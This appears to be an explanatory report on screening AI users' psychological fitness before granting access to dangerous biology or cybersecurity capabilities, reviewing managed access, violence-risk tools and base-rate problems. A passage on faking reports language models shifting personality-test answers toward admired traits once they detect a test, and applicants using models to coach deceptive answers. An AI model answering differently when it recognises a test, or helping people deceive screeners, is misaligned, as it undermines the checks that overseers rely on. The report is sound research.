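# Screening users' psychological fitness before granting access to dangerous AI capabilities

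## What would it mean to screen AI users for psychological fitness?

Psychological fitness screening means assessing a person's mental state, personality or judgement to decide whether they may have access to something dangerous. The practice is much older than AI. Some countries require gun licence applicants to provide a medical or psychological certificate. Germany sends drivers whose fitness is in doubt to a medical-psychological assessment (MPU in German), which they must pass to keep or regain a licence. Armed forces and high-security laboratories run personnel reliability programmes, which assess employees for as long as they handle nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens or similar materials.

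AI developers now face a related problem because their strongest systems can help with work that could also cause mass harm. They offer some of that help only to approved users. So far, approval has depended mostly on users' names, employers and stated purposes. Whether it should also depend on their psychology remains an open question.

### What developers restrict, and why

A dangerous capability is an AI ability that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The same ability is usually valuable too, so developers don't remove it.

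Biology gives the clearest example. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. But such a person's request can look just like a drug company's. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore runs automated filters that pass questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. In August 2026 it loosened those filters, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests, but professional research questions stayed blocked.

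In cybersecurity too, a model that can find a flaw for an engineer to repair can find the same flaw for an intruder. In early October 2026, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

This kind of arrangement is called managed access. A developer gives a capability only to approved users, usually in tiers with stricter checks for riskier uses. The restricted product can use the same model as the public one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Much of the protection therefore depends on how well Anthropic chooses among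 the applicants.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, offers a reason why it might matter so much who gets access. Amodei observes that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the two have seldom met in one person. Someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a disciplined personality and a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers mostly lacks the skill and patience. A sufficiently capable model would give the loner the biologist's skill, so the ability to kill many people would no longer be largely limited to those without the motive.

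Amodei also considers the objection that violent people may never want to use biological weapons, because the weapons could infect them, are hard to aim at particular victims, and take months of careful work that most of them may not have the patience for. He finds this too weak to rely on, since even if the motive is very rare, it would take only one person who has it. If he is right, motive becomes the rarest requirement for an attack, and much of the intuitive appeal of psychological screening comes from the natural wish to test for it.

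### Four things a developer can check

Before giving someone access to a dangerous capability, a developer can check their identity, their reasons for wanting access, their past conduct, and their character.

Identity is the simplest thing to check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a user to show a physical government photo ID and says they may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who the person is. Checking purpose takes more work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the mission of the applicant's institution, and proof that the applicant belongs to that institution. Verifying who a user is, whom they work for and why they want access is called know-your-customer (KYC), a practice taken from banking.

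A conduct-based check is a decision based on what a user has done, such as repeatedly requesting weapon designs, not on what kind of person they seem to be. This requires records of what users do. Anthropic, for example, makes data retention a condition of its programme for cybersecurity professionals so that it can watch for misuse.

All of these checks can miss a person with genuine credentials and a bad motive. Amodei lists Bruce Ivins, the US biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, among the rare people who had both skill and motive. Ivins had a real name, a real employer and a legitimate reason to work with anthrax, so he would presumably have passed a check on identity, affiliation and purpose. A check on conduct could have caught him only if he had done something suspicious where someone was looking. An assessment of the person might fill this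 gap, if such assessments work.

Assessing the person can mean two things. Psychological fitness screening looks at mental state, personality or judgement, while character screening judges trustworthiness from past conduct, references and records, without a clinical assessment. The line between character screening and a conduct-based check is less clear, because both use facts about behaviour and differ in what they infer from them. Suppose an applicant has a conviction for breaking into a company's network. A developer that bars everyone with such a conviction is applying a rule about conduct, while one that treats it as one sign among several that the applicant can't be trusted is judging character.

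### What screening could look like, and whom it would look for

Forms of screening differ in cost and, more importantly, in who controls the evidence. A questionnaire is cheap enough to give to every applicant, but the applicant supplies all the answers and knows that access depends on them. In a clinical interview, a psychologist or psychiatrist can follow up on odd answers and observe the applicant's reactions. This takes professional time for every applicant, and the clinician still learns mostly what the applicant chooses to tell. Health records show diagnoses and hospital admissions only for people who sought treatment, and criminal records cover only people the police caught. References come from people who may have observed the applicant for years, but a security researcher who works alone may have fewer such people to ask than someone in a university laboratory. Unlike a gun shop,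 a developer could also try to infer a user's state of mind from the user's own chats with the model.

Whether any of this is good or bad depends on which kind of person the developer is trying to find, and there are at least three quite different kinds.

Deliberate attackers seek access in order to cause harm. They include Amodei's disturbed loner, but also ideologically motivated terrorists, who may spend years on a plan, and people working for a state weapons programme. Many would have no mental disorder for a clinician to find. Attackers would also lie. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and they have no obvious reason to be more candid on a personality questionnaire. A test for this group therefore has to rest on evidence that the applicant does not control.

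A reckless user may cause harm without intending to, like a security researcher who tries out an attack on a hospital's network without permission, or a biologist who skips a containment step to save a week. Reckless users have less reason to lie than malicious ones, but they may well be poor judges of their own carelessness. Screeners can more usefully assess their knowledge of the rules, their judgement in realistic scenarios and any history of safety breaches. Training or supervision might remove much of the risk, so refusing access need not be the only response.

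A person in an acute crisis, such as a psychotic episode, a suicidal period, or a rage after losing a job, is dangerous for a limited time. The crisis may begin long after the developer has approved the account, so only repeated observation could catch it. The sensible response would be temporary, such as suspending access and pointing the person to help. How much this case matters probably depends on the capability. If making a biological weapon takes weeks or months even with a model's guidance, as Amodei expects, many crises would pass before the work was done. A cyberattack could be quicker, particularly for someone who already has access to the target.

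A single verdict of "fit" or "unfit" would not distinguish between these cases. A calm, organised attacker could pass a test for acute distress, while someone with well-managed depression who belongs to none of the three groups could fail a crude version of it.

### Who has proposed anything close

No prominent proposal for controlling dangerous AI capabilities appears to include a psychological test of the user, though several ideas come close in different ways.

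One proposal is an "AI driver's licence", which would require people to take a short course in ethics and safety, pass an exam and prove their identity before using advanced systems. The exam would test what people had learned in about five to twelve hours of study, so it has little in common with an examination of a driver's mental fitness. The licence's proponents prefer to leave out even background checks, because these would make it slower to get and more expensive. The scheme might help with reckless users, but a deliberate attacker could study for the exam and pass.

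*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a fuller system of user tiers, run by regulators rather than developers. Learning systems would be open to anyone, including anonymous users. Research and development systems would require registration, identity checks and usage records as their capability rises, and frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need. Although the paper is about who should have access to which systems, its vetting criteria cover only identity, need, organisational responsibility and technical safeguards, not psychology or character.

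Toh and Jain also point out that no screening scheme can restrict access to capabilities that are available in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Once the files are public, the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw access, and other people can strip out the safety training for a few hundred dollars.

The proposals that do assess users' psychology concern companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. In the blog post *AI Companions and Behavioral Screening*, Szczesny suggests a short set of behavioural tests, repeated so that a user's level of access can change with their risk. Szczesny came to the idea after spending four hours playing a vulnerable teenager with such a chatbot, and argues that age checks miss people over 18 who are still easily harmed. Repeated testing would suit a person in crisis,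 but Szczesny is concerned with harm to the user, whereas a dangerous capability mainly threatens other people.

China has gone further and written something similar into law. An earlier version of its rules required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, and to intervene in cases of "extreme emotions or addiction" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the duties they impose. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must respond with calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If a life is at risk, it must contact a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows signs of addiction, it must display pop-up reminders that the user is talking to an AI. The rules oblige companies to watch users'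 mental condition in order to protect them, but nobody has to pass a fitness test to get access. They also exclude work assistants and scientific research tools that offer no continuing emotional interaction, and most dangerous capabilities would be found in those products.

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a psychological assessment among its published access requirements. For Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite, OpenAI weighs identity and trust verification, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. "Risk" could in principle be read broadly, but the published criteria don't mention mental health or personality. The closest thing to character screening is in OpenAI's terms for biology research, which leave any judgement of individual scientists to their employer and refer to the customer's own controls against insider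 threats, including background checks "where appropriate".

### How to measure whether a test works

Suppose a developer adopted a test. Judging it requires five numbers, which can be defined using an invented example. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 are dangerous, meaning they would misuse the capability. The test flags or clears each applicant.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
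| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a population that will do the thing being predicted, here 50 people in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous people whom the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless people whom the test clears, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The 95 harmless people whom the test flags are false positives.

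A developer deciding what to do about a flagged applicant needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV). This is the share of flagged people who are truly dangerous, and here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

PPV is easy to confuse with sensitivity. This test's sensitivity is 80%, because it flags four out of five dangerous people, but its PPV is only about 30%, because seven out of ten of the people it flags are harmless. PPV also depends on the base rate, so the same test can have a very different PPV in another population. The 5% base rate used here keeps the table small and is not an estimate for real applicants.

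Many psychological tests produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold at which a person is flagged. A lower threshold catches more dangerous people but also flags more harmless ones. Researchers often compare tests without fixing a threshold by using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test scores a random dangerous person above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The 1,000 applicants above form 47,500 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless person, and a test with an AUC of 0.7 would rank 33,250 of those pairs correctly if no scores were tied. AUC measures only how well a test ranks people, so the developer still needs a threshold and a base rate to work out how many of the flagged applicants are dangerous.

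## How accurately do psychological assessments predict serious violence?

Psychologists and psychiatrists have tried to predict violence for decades, mostly to help decide when to release patients or prisoners and how closely to supervise them afterwards. Their best-studied tools do clearly better than chance. Given one person who went on to be violent and one who didn't, a typical tool gives the violent one the higher risk score about seven times in ten. But almost all of this research concerns ordinary assaults by people who already had a criminal or psychiatric history. A developer screening biologists or security researchers would be using these tools in a very different setting.

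### How the instruments work

To build an actuarial instrument, researchers start with a large group whose later behaviour they know, find which facts best separated the violent people from the rest, and give each fact a weight. To assess someone new, a clinician looks up the same facts, and a formula turns them into a score or a probability without using the clinician's own impression. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), for instance, has 12 numerically rated items, including a measure of psychopathy (Whiting, Mallett and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*). Such formulas rely heavily on fixed facts like sex and age at first offence. These facts predict violence but are little help in planning treatment or judging whether it has worked (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021, *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*).

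Structured professional judgement uses a fixed list of risk factors but leaves the conclusion to the clinician. The best-known tool is the HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical and Risk Management). *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites an international survey of 2,000 clinicians that found the HCR-20's second version was the most commonly used aid for assessing violence risk.

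The current version, the third, has seven steps. An assessor gathers information from interviews, observation and files, and rates 20 risk factors as present, partly present or absent. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* lists the factors. Ten concern the person's history: violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, trauma, violent attitudes, and response to treatment or supervision. Five concern the past six months: insight, violent thoughts or intentions, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, and response to treatment. The last five concern the next six months: professional care, living situation, personal support, likely response to treatment, and ability to cope with stress.

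The remaining steps turn the list into a plan. Suppose a man attacked a neighbour after he stopped taking antipsychotic medication. The assessor decides which factors matter in his case (the missed medication may matter more than his patchy employment), explains in writing why he was violent, and describes how it could happen again, perhaps after a move to a town where no clinic knows him. The assessor then recommends ways to prevent this and rates the risks of future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence, each as low, moderate or high. The process is slow, and Sánchez SanSegundo, Ferrer-Cascales and colleagues needed two to three hours of interviews per patient to complete the HCR-20 and a similar tool for suicide risk in a Spanish secure hospital (*Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, 2018).

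Psychopathy ratings measure a personality type whose features include manipulation, lack of empathy or remorse, and irresponsibility. A trained rater using the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum total of 40. Researchers have set the threshold for psychopathy from 25, for ratings based on files alone, to 30, for ratings that add an interview, according to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*. Clinicians and courts often treat the checklist as a forecast, although it was built to describe personality.

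Personality inventories are much cheaper, because the person being assessed does most of the work. In the MMPI-3, the latest edition of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, people mark 335 statements about themselves "true" or "false", according to EBSCO's *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI)*. A psychologist then interprets their profile of scores across many scales. Candidates for police and fire service jobs already take the test. *Associations Between MMPI-3 and Psychosocial History Findings Obtained in Preemployment Evaluations* (2023) compared the scores of about 1,900 such candidates with their life histories. The comparison is a reasonable check on whether the scales measure something real, but it doesn't show that they predict what a candidate will do years later.

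### How well they predict violence

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 violence risk assessment tools used on people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals, which often take offenders who would otherwise go to prison. The studies covered 10,460 people, mostly men, in 12 high-income countries. Nearly all the studies relied on records of new offences, so they would have missed unreported assaults.

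For their main analysis, Ogonah and colleagues kept only independent tests with at least 100 participants. The pooled area under the curve (AUC) for violent reoffending was 0.69 for both the second version of the HCR-20 and the VRAG, and 0.64 for the Static-99, a tool designed for sexual offending. The highest figure, 0.72, came from the H10, which consists of the ten historical items of the HCR-20. These estimates overlap too much to show which tool is most accurate. But adding ratings of the patient's current state and future plans didn't visibly improve the ranking, so much of these tools' predictive accuracy seems to come from information about a person's past.

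Only nine of the 50 studies reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values. For violent reoffending, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 80% and specificity from 55% to 85%. A tool with the lowest sensitivity would miss two-thirds of the people who go on to reoffend violently, and one with the lowest specificity would flag nearly half of those who don't.

The quality of the research is also poor. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, largely because researchers hadn't checked calibration, meaning whether about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% turn violent. The rating may be too harsh, since the checklist behind it comes from general medicine. The tools could also be better than they look, because clinicians may prevent violence by closely supervising patients they rate as high risk, which makes a correct warning look like a false positive.

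Supporters of the HCR-20 don't claim much higher accuracy. Minoudis and colleagues, who include two of the tool's creators, call its predictive validity "moderate in absolute terms" and at least as good as that of its competitors. Sánchez SanSegundo and colleagues reported better results in a Spanish hospital, with 73% sensitivity and 84% specificity, but they studied only 51 patients and counted verbal threats as violence. For physical violence alone, specificity fell to 75%, and only 31% of the flagged patients were violent.

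Researchers have also seldom tested the HCR-20 as clinicians are meant to use it. Its developers advised clinicians against adding up the ratings, but Challinor and colleagues found that 92% of the 191 studies of the second version relied on such totals. None of the 21 studies of the third version examined the steps on scenarios or management. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003), in *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, did test clinicians' final judgements and found that they added predictive value to the numerical scores. The totals may therefore understate how accurately the full procedure predicts violence. Challinor and colleagues found only one study designed to test whether the procedure prevents violence.

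Psychopathy scores predict violence no better than the other measures. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, combined earlier meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people and found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and a broad set of outcomes, from aggression in questionnaires to violent reoffending. If scores follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.66. They still regard psychopathy as one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among mental conditions. Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?*, accept that the checklist predicts crime, "though with important limitations", but found no evidence that it predicts a lack of conscience. The finding about conscience matters more for AI access, because a developer would want the checklist to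 detect people who would not care about killing strangers. Some definitions of psychopathy include past antisocial behaviour, which makes the link with later antisocial behaviour partly circular.

### Ruling people out and beating unaided judgement

Defenders of these tools can reasonably reply that the tools should be used to identify people who almost certainly won't be violent, rather than to predict who will be. The tools may do better at this, and clinicians could then spend their time on everyone else.

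*A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* (Singh, Grann and colleagues, 2012) describes a screen for violence risk based on Swedish records of 13,806 patients discharged from hospital with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. It gives one point each for being male, being young, having a criminal conviction, misusing alcohol and misusing drugs. Anyone with fewer than two points passes. Singh and colleagues used half the patients to develop the screen and the other half to check it. In the development half, they could follow 5,666 patients for five years. The screen cleared 1,983 of them, of whom 22 were convicted of a violent crime, and flagged the other 3,683, of whom 202 were convicted of one.

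The Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV) is a more elaborate calculator with 16 items, most of which clinicians already collect. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness*, developed it from the records of 75,158 Swedish patients with schizophrenia-type or bipolar disorders. In regions of the country set aside for testing, it reached an AUC of 0.89, far above the usual range. The strongest predictor was a previous conviction for violence, which raised the odds of another within a year about fivefold.

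OxMIV was less accurate when researchers tested it on new groups. Whiting and colleagues applied it to 1,145 people assessed by early psychosis services in two English counties and found an AUC of 0.75. *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour* reports an AUC of 0.67 in 637 Dutch patients followed for three years. The English study counted violence that never reached a court, so some of the difference comes from what researchers measured. But the original formula also predicted less than a fifth of the violence that occurred in the English group, and the researchers had to adjust it before using its probabilities. A developer screening a new population would face the same problem, and would have hardly any known attackers to base the adjustment on.

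Even so, OxMIV arguably did better than clinicians without a tool. In the English study, clinicians using their own judgement had identified a risk of violence in only 40% of the people who became violent within a year. OxMIV flagged 71%, partly because it flagged far more people overall, about 440 against the clinicians' 167. A larger share of the clinicians' warnings proved correct. Whiting and colleagues therefore also compared the two using explicit weights for missed cases and false alarms, and OxMIV still did better across a range of plausible weights. Consistent with this, Challinor and colleagues note that the advantage of statistical prediction over unstructured clinical assessment has been known for over half a century.

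| Method and group | Source | Violent | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged people who were violent (PPV) | Cleared people who were not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-item screen, Sweden, 5 years | Singh and colleagues | 4% | 90% | 36% | 5.5% | 99% |
| OxMIV, Sweden, 1 year | Fazel and colleagues | About 1% | 62% | 94% | 11% | Over 99% |
| OxMIV, England, 1 year | Whiting and colleagues | 11% | 71% | 66% | 22% | 95% |
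| Clinicians alone, England, 1 year | Whiting and colleagues | 11% | 40% | 89% | 31% | 92% |

The high figures in the last column mostly reflect how uncommon violence was to begin with. Among the Swedish patients with schizophrenia, 96% had no violent conviction after five years, so clearing everyone without a test would have been right 96% of the time. The screen raised that to 99%, which is a real gain because it cut the risk among cleared patients from about 4% to 1% at almost no cost. For a much rarer outcome, though, a test could be right about nearly everyone it cleared even if it detected nobody.

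The defence also depends on what happens to people the test flags. Singh and colleagues intended their screen to lead to a fuller assessment, and Whiting and colleagues wanted OxMIV to guide offers of "non-harmful interventions". A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary interview or some extra support. If a developer refused access to everyone who was flagged, the same error would deny a harmless scientist the tool. The comparison with unaided judgement is the more useful part of the defence for AI companies, because if staff are going to form impressions of applicants anyway, a structured procedure would probably be better than relying on those impressions.

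### Does mental disorder identify dangerous people?

Some diagnoses are associated with more violence, so a developer might consider a simpler rule, such as refusing access to people who have them. Chow, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 16 studies and found violence in 9.4% of people with a personality disorder, compared with 2.0% of the general population. Their main estimate was that people with a personality disorder had 4.5 times the odds of violence.

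Even so, more than nine in ten people with a personality disorder were not violent in these studies. About 8% of people worldwide have a personality disorder. If the rates above held across such a population, the rule would also miss around seven in ten violent people, because they would have no such diagnosis.

The risk also varies greatly between diagnoses. Chow and colleagues found no clear link with violence for avoidant or dependent personality disorder. Antisocial personality disorder had the strongest link, multiplying the odds by 7.6, but clinicians diagnose it partly from a record of antisocial behaviour. Substance misuse also explains part of the link. In studies of antisocial personality disorder that accounted for it, the odds were 3.9 times those of the general population, compared with 10.8 times in studies that didn't. Knowing only that someone is mentally ill is therefore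 a poor guide to their risk, and even among people with a more specific diagnosis, most are harmless.

### Would the results carry over to AI users?

*Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* notes that researchers have tested violence tools mainly on offenders and forensic patients, and less on the general public. Applicants for advanced AI access would differ even from the general public. Offenders in the study by Minoudis and colleagues averaged 16.7 out of a possible 20 on the HCR-20's historical items, while most professional biologists would presumably score close to zero. A tool that can separate people who score 14 from people who score 19 may be of no use to a developer assessing applicants who all score 0 or 1.

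The outcome is also different. Ogonah and colleagues cite an estimate that about 12% of patients from secure hospitals are reconvicted of a violent offence within two years of leaving. Those offences are mostly common ones, such as assaults, robberies and threats, and many happen in anger or during a psychotic episode. Building a biological weapon would take months of planning and self-control. *The complex interplay between mental health and extreme forms of violence*, a 2026 editorial by Allely and Zappalà, describes forensic psychologist Reid Meloy's distinction between affective violence, an emotional reaction to a perceived threat, and predatory violence, which is planned and involves little arousal or conscious emotion. Signs of instability and poor coping should be more informative about affective violence than predatory violence.

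Some items might lower a person's estimated risk when they should raise it. OxMIV includes income and education, and people with more of either had slightly lower estimated odds of violence, although the effect of education could be due to chance. A well-paid, middle-aged scientist with no criminal record would look safe on nearly every item that matters in these formulas. But someone would also need money, training and a clean record to carry out a sophisticated attack. Researchers can't correct for this in the usual way, by fitting a formula to past attacks, because there have been far too few attacks by such people.

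### Lone attackers, mass shooters and Aum Shinrikyo

Studies of mass killers come closer to the harm that developers fear. They find more psychological trouble than would be expected by chance, but no profile that a screener could use. In a 2015 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Emily Corner and Paul Gill found that the odds of mental illness were about 13 times higher among them than among comparable terrorists who belonged to groups. Allely and Zappalà cite research suggesting that nearly all public mass shooters may have had mental health problems, a much wider category than diagnosed illness.

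Taken at face value, that would give a test for "mental health problems" very high sensitivity. But it would barely help a developer estimate the test's PPV, because a huge number of people have such problems and never attack anyone. Researchers also look for these problems after an attack, when relatives and journalists are searching the person's past for an explanation. Allely and Zappalà warn against treating mental health as irrelevant, but they conclude that a diagnosis alone cannot reliably explain, predict or prevent a mass shooting.

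The more specific signs have similar problems. Social isolation is a natural sign to screen for, given Amodei's worry about the disturbed loner. Lankford and Silva, whose work Allely and Zappalà summarise, studied 123 public mass shooters in the United States between 2000 and 2024. The isolated ones had more mental health difficulties and carried out more destructive attacks, but 67 of the 123 were not isolated. A review of school shooters in the same collection found that the published studies lacked data on most of the characteristics it was meant to compare. Another paper in the collection describes "extreme overvalued beliefs", which are absolute, emotionally charged convictions that a person shares with others. Someone can hold such beliefs without being psychotic, so an examination for mental illness could miss them.

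The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows how little an individual assessment might reveal about skilled attackers. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Masami Tsuchiya, a trained chemist, led the sarin's production. The five men who released it included a heart surgeon, Ikuo Hayashi, and two physics graduates. Their careers before they joined Aum gave little sign that they would become violent. The group also tried and failed to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, which suggests that it had the motive for a biological attack but not enough skill.

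An organisation like Aum could have responded to a developer's screening by choosing a member with good credentials and a calm manner to apply. The most important facts about that applicant would have been that they belonged to the group and obeyed its leader, and a personality test measures neither. Corner and Gill's comparison also suggests that people who attack in groups are less likely to show mental illness than those who act alone. Psychological screening may therefore be weakest against the attackers who can pool the most skill. But Aum is only one case, and skilled people can also act alone, as Bruce Ivins seems to have done. There are too few skilled groups or skilled lone attackers to test a screening method on.

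### Can applicants fake the answers?

Anyone who wants access has a reason to look stable and kind. Test designers have long known this, so they include validity scales to flag answers that seem too good to be true. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* describes three of these scales in the MMPI-2, an older and longer edition of the inventory. The Lie scale includes the statement "I do not always tell the truth". Almost everyone could honestly answer "true", so a person who repeatedly denies such ordinary faults looks suspicious. A second scale detects defensiveness more subtly, with items such as "criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". The third detects people who present themselves as highly virtuous and extremely well adjusted.

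People score higher on these scales when they have a reason to seem healthy. Parents in custody disputes have a strong one, and *MMPI-2-RF Profiles in Child Custody Litigants* cites a study in which 344 of them scored higher than the general population on both scales for under-reporting problems. But presumably most of these parents were ordinary people trying to make a good impression rather than dangerous people hiding something. If applicants for AI access behaved the same way, a strict threshold would flag many harmless people, and loosening it would let more liars through.

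A validity scale also can't recover the person's truthful answers. At best, it shows that the profile can't be trusted. Some items can't separate honest people from dishonest ones at all. For example, a gentle person and a poisoner hiding their intentions would both agree with "I've never desired to hurt someone," an item that *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives* quotes from another inventory.

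Applicants could use language models to help them fake a personality test. *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested several models with personality questionnaires. When a model had seen enough questions to work out that it was taking a personality test, its answers shifted towards traits that people admire. GPT-4's answers shifted by about 1.2 human standard deviations, which is very large, without any instruction to fake. An applicant could copy such answers from a phone during an unsupervised test, or rehearse with a model before a supervised one. The Lie scale might flag answers that were too perfect, but a model could also advise the applicant to admit to a few small faults. The experiment involved no human applicants and no validity scales, so it doesn't show how often a coached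 person would pass.

Assessments that draw on outside evidence are harder to fake. A trained rater can score the PCL-R from good institutional files without interviewing the person, and an HCR-20 assessor can check a patient's account against hospital or prison records. Those files exist because an institution has held and watched the person, often for years. Even so, 37 of the 225 cases in Minoudis and colleagues' study were missing at least one rating, because clinicians sometimes lacked the necessary case history. A typical researcher applying to use an AI model would have no such file.

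## What do those error rates imply when almost no applicant is dangerous?

If almost no applicant is dangerous, even a good test will flag more than a thousand harmless people for every attacker it finds. But one attack could do far more harm than a thousand wrongful refusals, so whether screening is worthwhile also depends on how much worse an attack would be than a wrongful refusal. Beyond a certain point, the harm from an attack becomes a reason to give nobody access, whatever their test result.

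### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to a dangerous capability, and 10 of them would use it to attempt grave harm. The developer gives everyone a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. These numbers are illustrative, and the assumed accuracy is generous. If scores follow normal distributions, the test has an AUC of about 0.90, compared with roughly 0.7 for a typical tool for predicting violence.

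| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 89,991 | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,006 | 89,994 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,006 applicants flagged, 7 are attackers, so the PPV is about 0.07%. The other three attackers pass the screen. A flagged applicant is seven times as likely as the average applicant to be an attacker, but the average risk is only 1 in 10,000, so a flagged applicant is still almost certainly harmless.

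In *Violence risk prediction in practice*, the psychiatrist Szmukler (2001) made the same objection to predicting violence by mental health patients. Szmukler imagined a test that correctly classifies 70% of violent patients and 70% of the others. If 20% of patients become violent, 37% of the test's warnings are correct. If 6% do, closer to the rate in an inner-city community service over six months, almost nine in ten warnings are wrong. Szmukler put the rate of homicide by patients with psychosis at about 1 in 10,000 a year and called prediction at that rate "meaningless". The worked example assumes the same rate of attackers.

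Raising the threshold for a flag can miss many more dangerous people while still leaving most flags wrong. *Risk assessment and receiver operating characteristic curves* (Szmukler and colleagues) examined results for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide in a group where about 7% of people were violent. At a threshold that caught 81% of the violent people, 14% of those flagged were violent. A much stricter threshold raised that share to 25% but caught only 15% of the violent people.

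Security agencies face a similar problem when they look for spies among their own staff. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a lie detector that had an AUC of 0.90, which it thought was better than real ones. If the threshold were set to catch 80% of the spies, the test would flag about 200 innocent employees for each spy it caught. The Council found that the base rate affected this ratio far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. False alarms can also do lasting harm. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers concerned were in effect suspended, sometimes for years.

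Testing people often to catch temporary crises would worsen the ratio of false positives to correct predictions. Someone is much less likely to act in the next day than in the next year, so a daily test has a much lower base rate. *Suicide risk assessment* models this effect for patients who have recently left psychiatric hospital. Predicting suicide over a year produces about 77 false positives for each correct prediction, while predicting it over a day produces at least 4,600.

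### Can a test with so many false alarms still be useful?

Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, replied to this kind of criticism with the example of an airport metal detector, which shows that a low PPV doesn't mean a test is bad. Suppose the detector sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and stays silent for 90% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon, 99% of the alarms are false. Yet the detector is very accurate, and passengers put up with it because a false alarm inconveniences them so little.

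The comparison works less well if a flag leads to refusal. It also depends on airport staff being able to search a passenger and find out whether there is a gun. Doctors can follow a suspicious X-ray with a biopsy, but *Probability and loss* (Large and Nielssen, 2011) points out that no such diagnostic test exists for future behaviour. Spending one working day on each of the 10,006 flagged applicants would take a single investigator about 45 years, and many of the investigations would probably end without a clear answer.

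Medicine accepts treating many people to help one. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014) cites a figure of 53 heart bypass operations to prevent one death over five years. It compares this with an estimate that a hospital using a typical violence tool would have to detain five people to prevent one violent act, if 10% of patients would become violent. It adds that the number would be much higher for killings, which are far rarer. Large and Nielssen estimate that preventing one killing of a stranger might mean detaining 35,000 people with schizophrenia for a year. The AI example requires 1,429 refusals to stop one attacker from getting access, although losing access to a model is a much smaller burden than being detained.

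Adding up harms in this way also faces a moral objection. Roychowdhury and Adshead report Walker's suggestion that preventing violence may justify wrongly detaining people only when they have already committed harm of the same kind. Hardly any applicants for AI access will have attempted a mass killing. But Walker was writing about detention, and a company needs less justification to withhold a risky product than a state needs to lock someone up.

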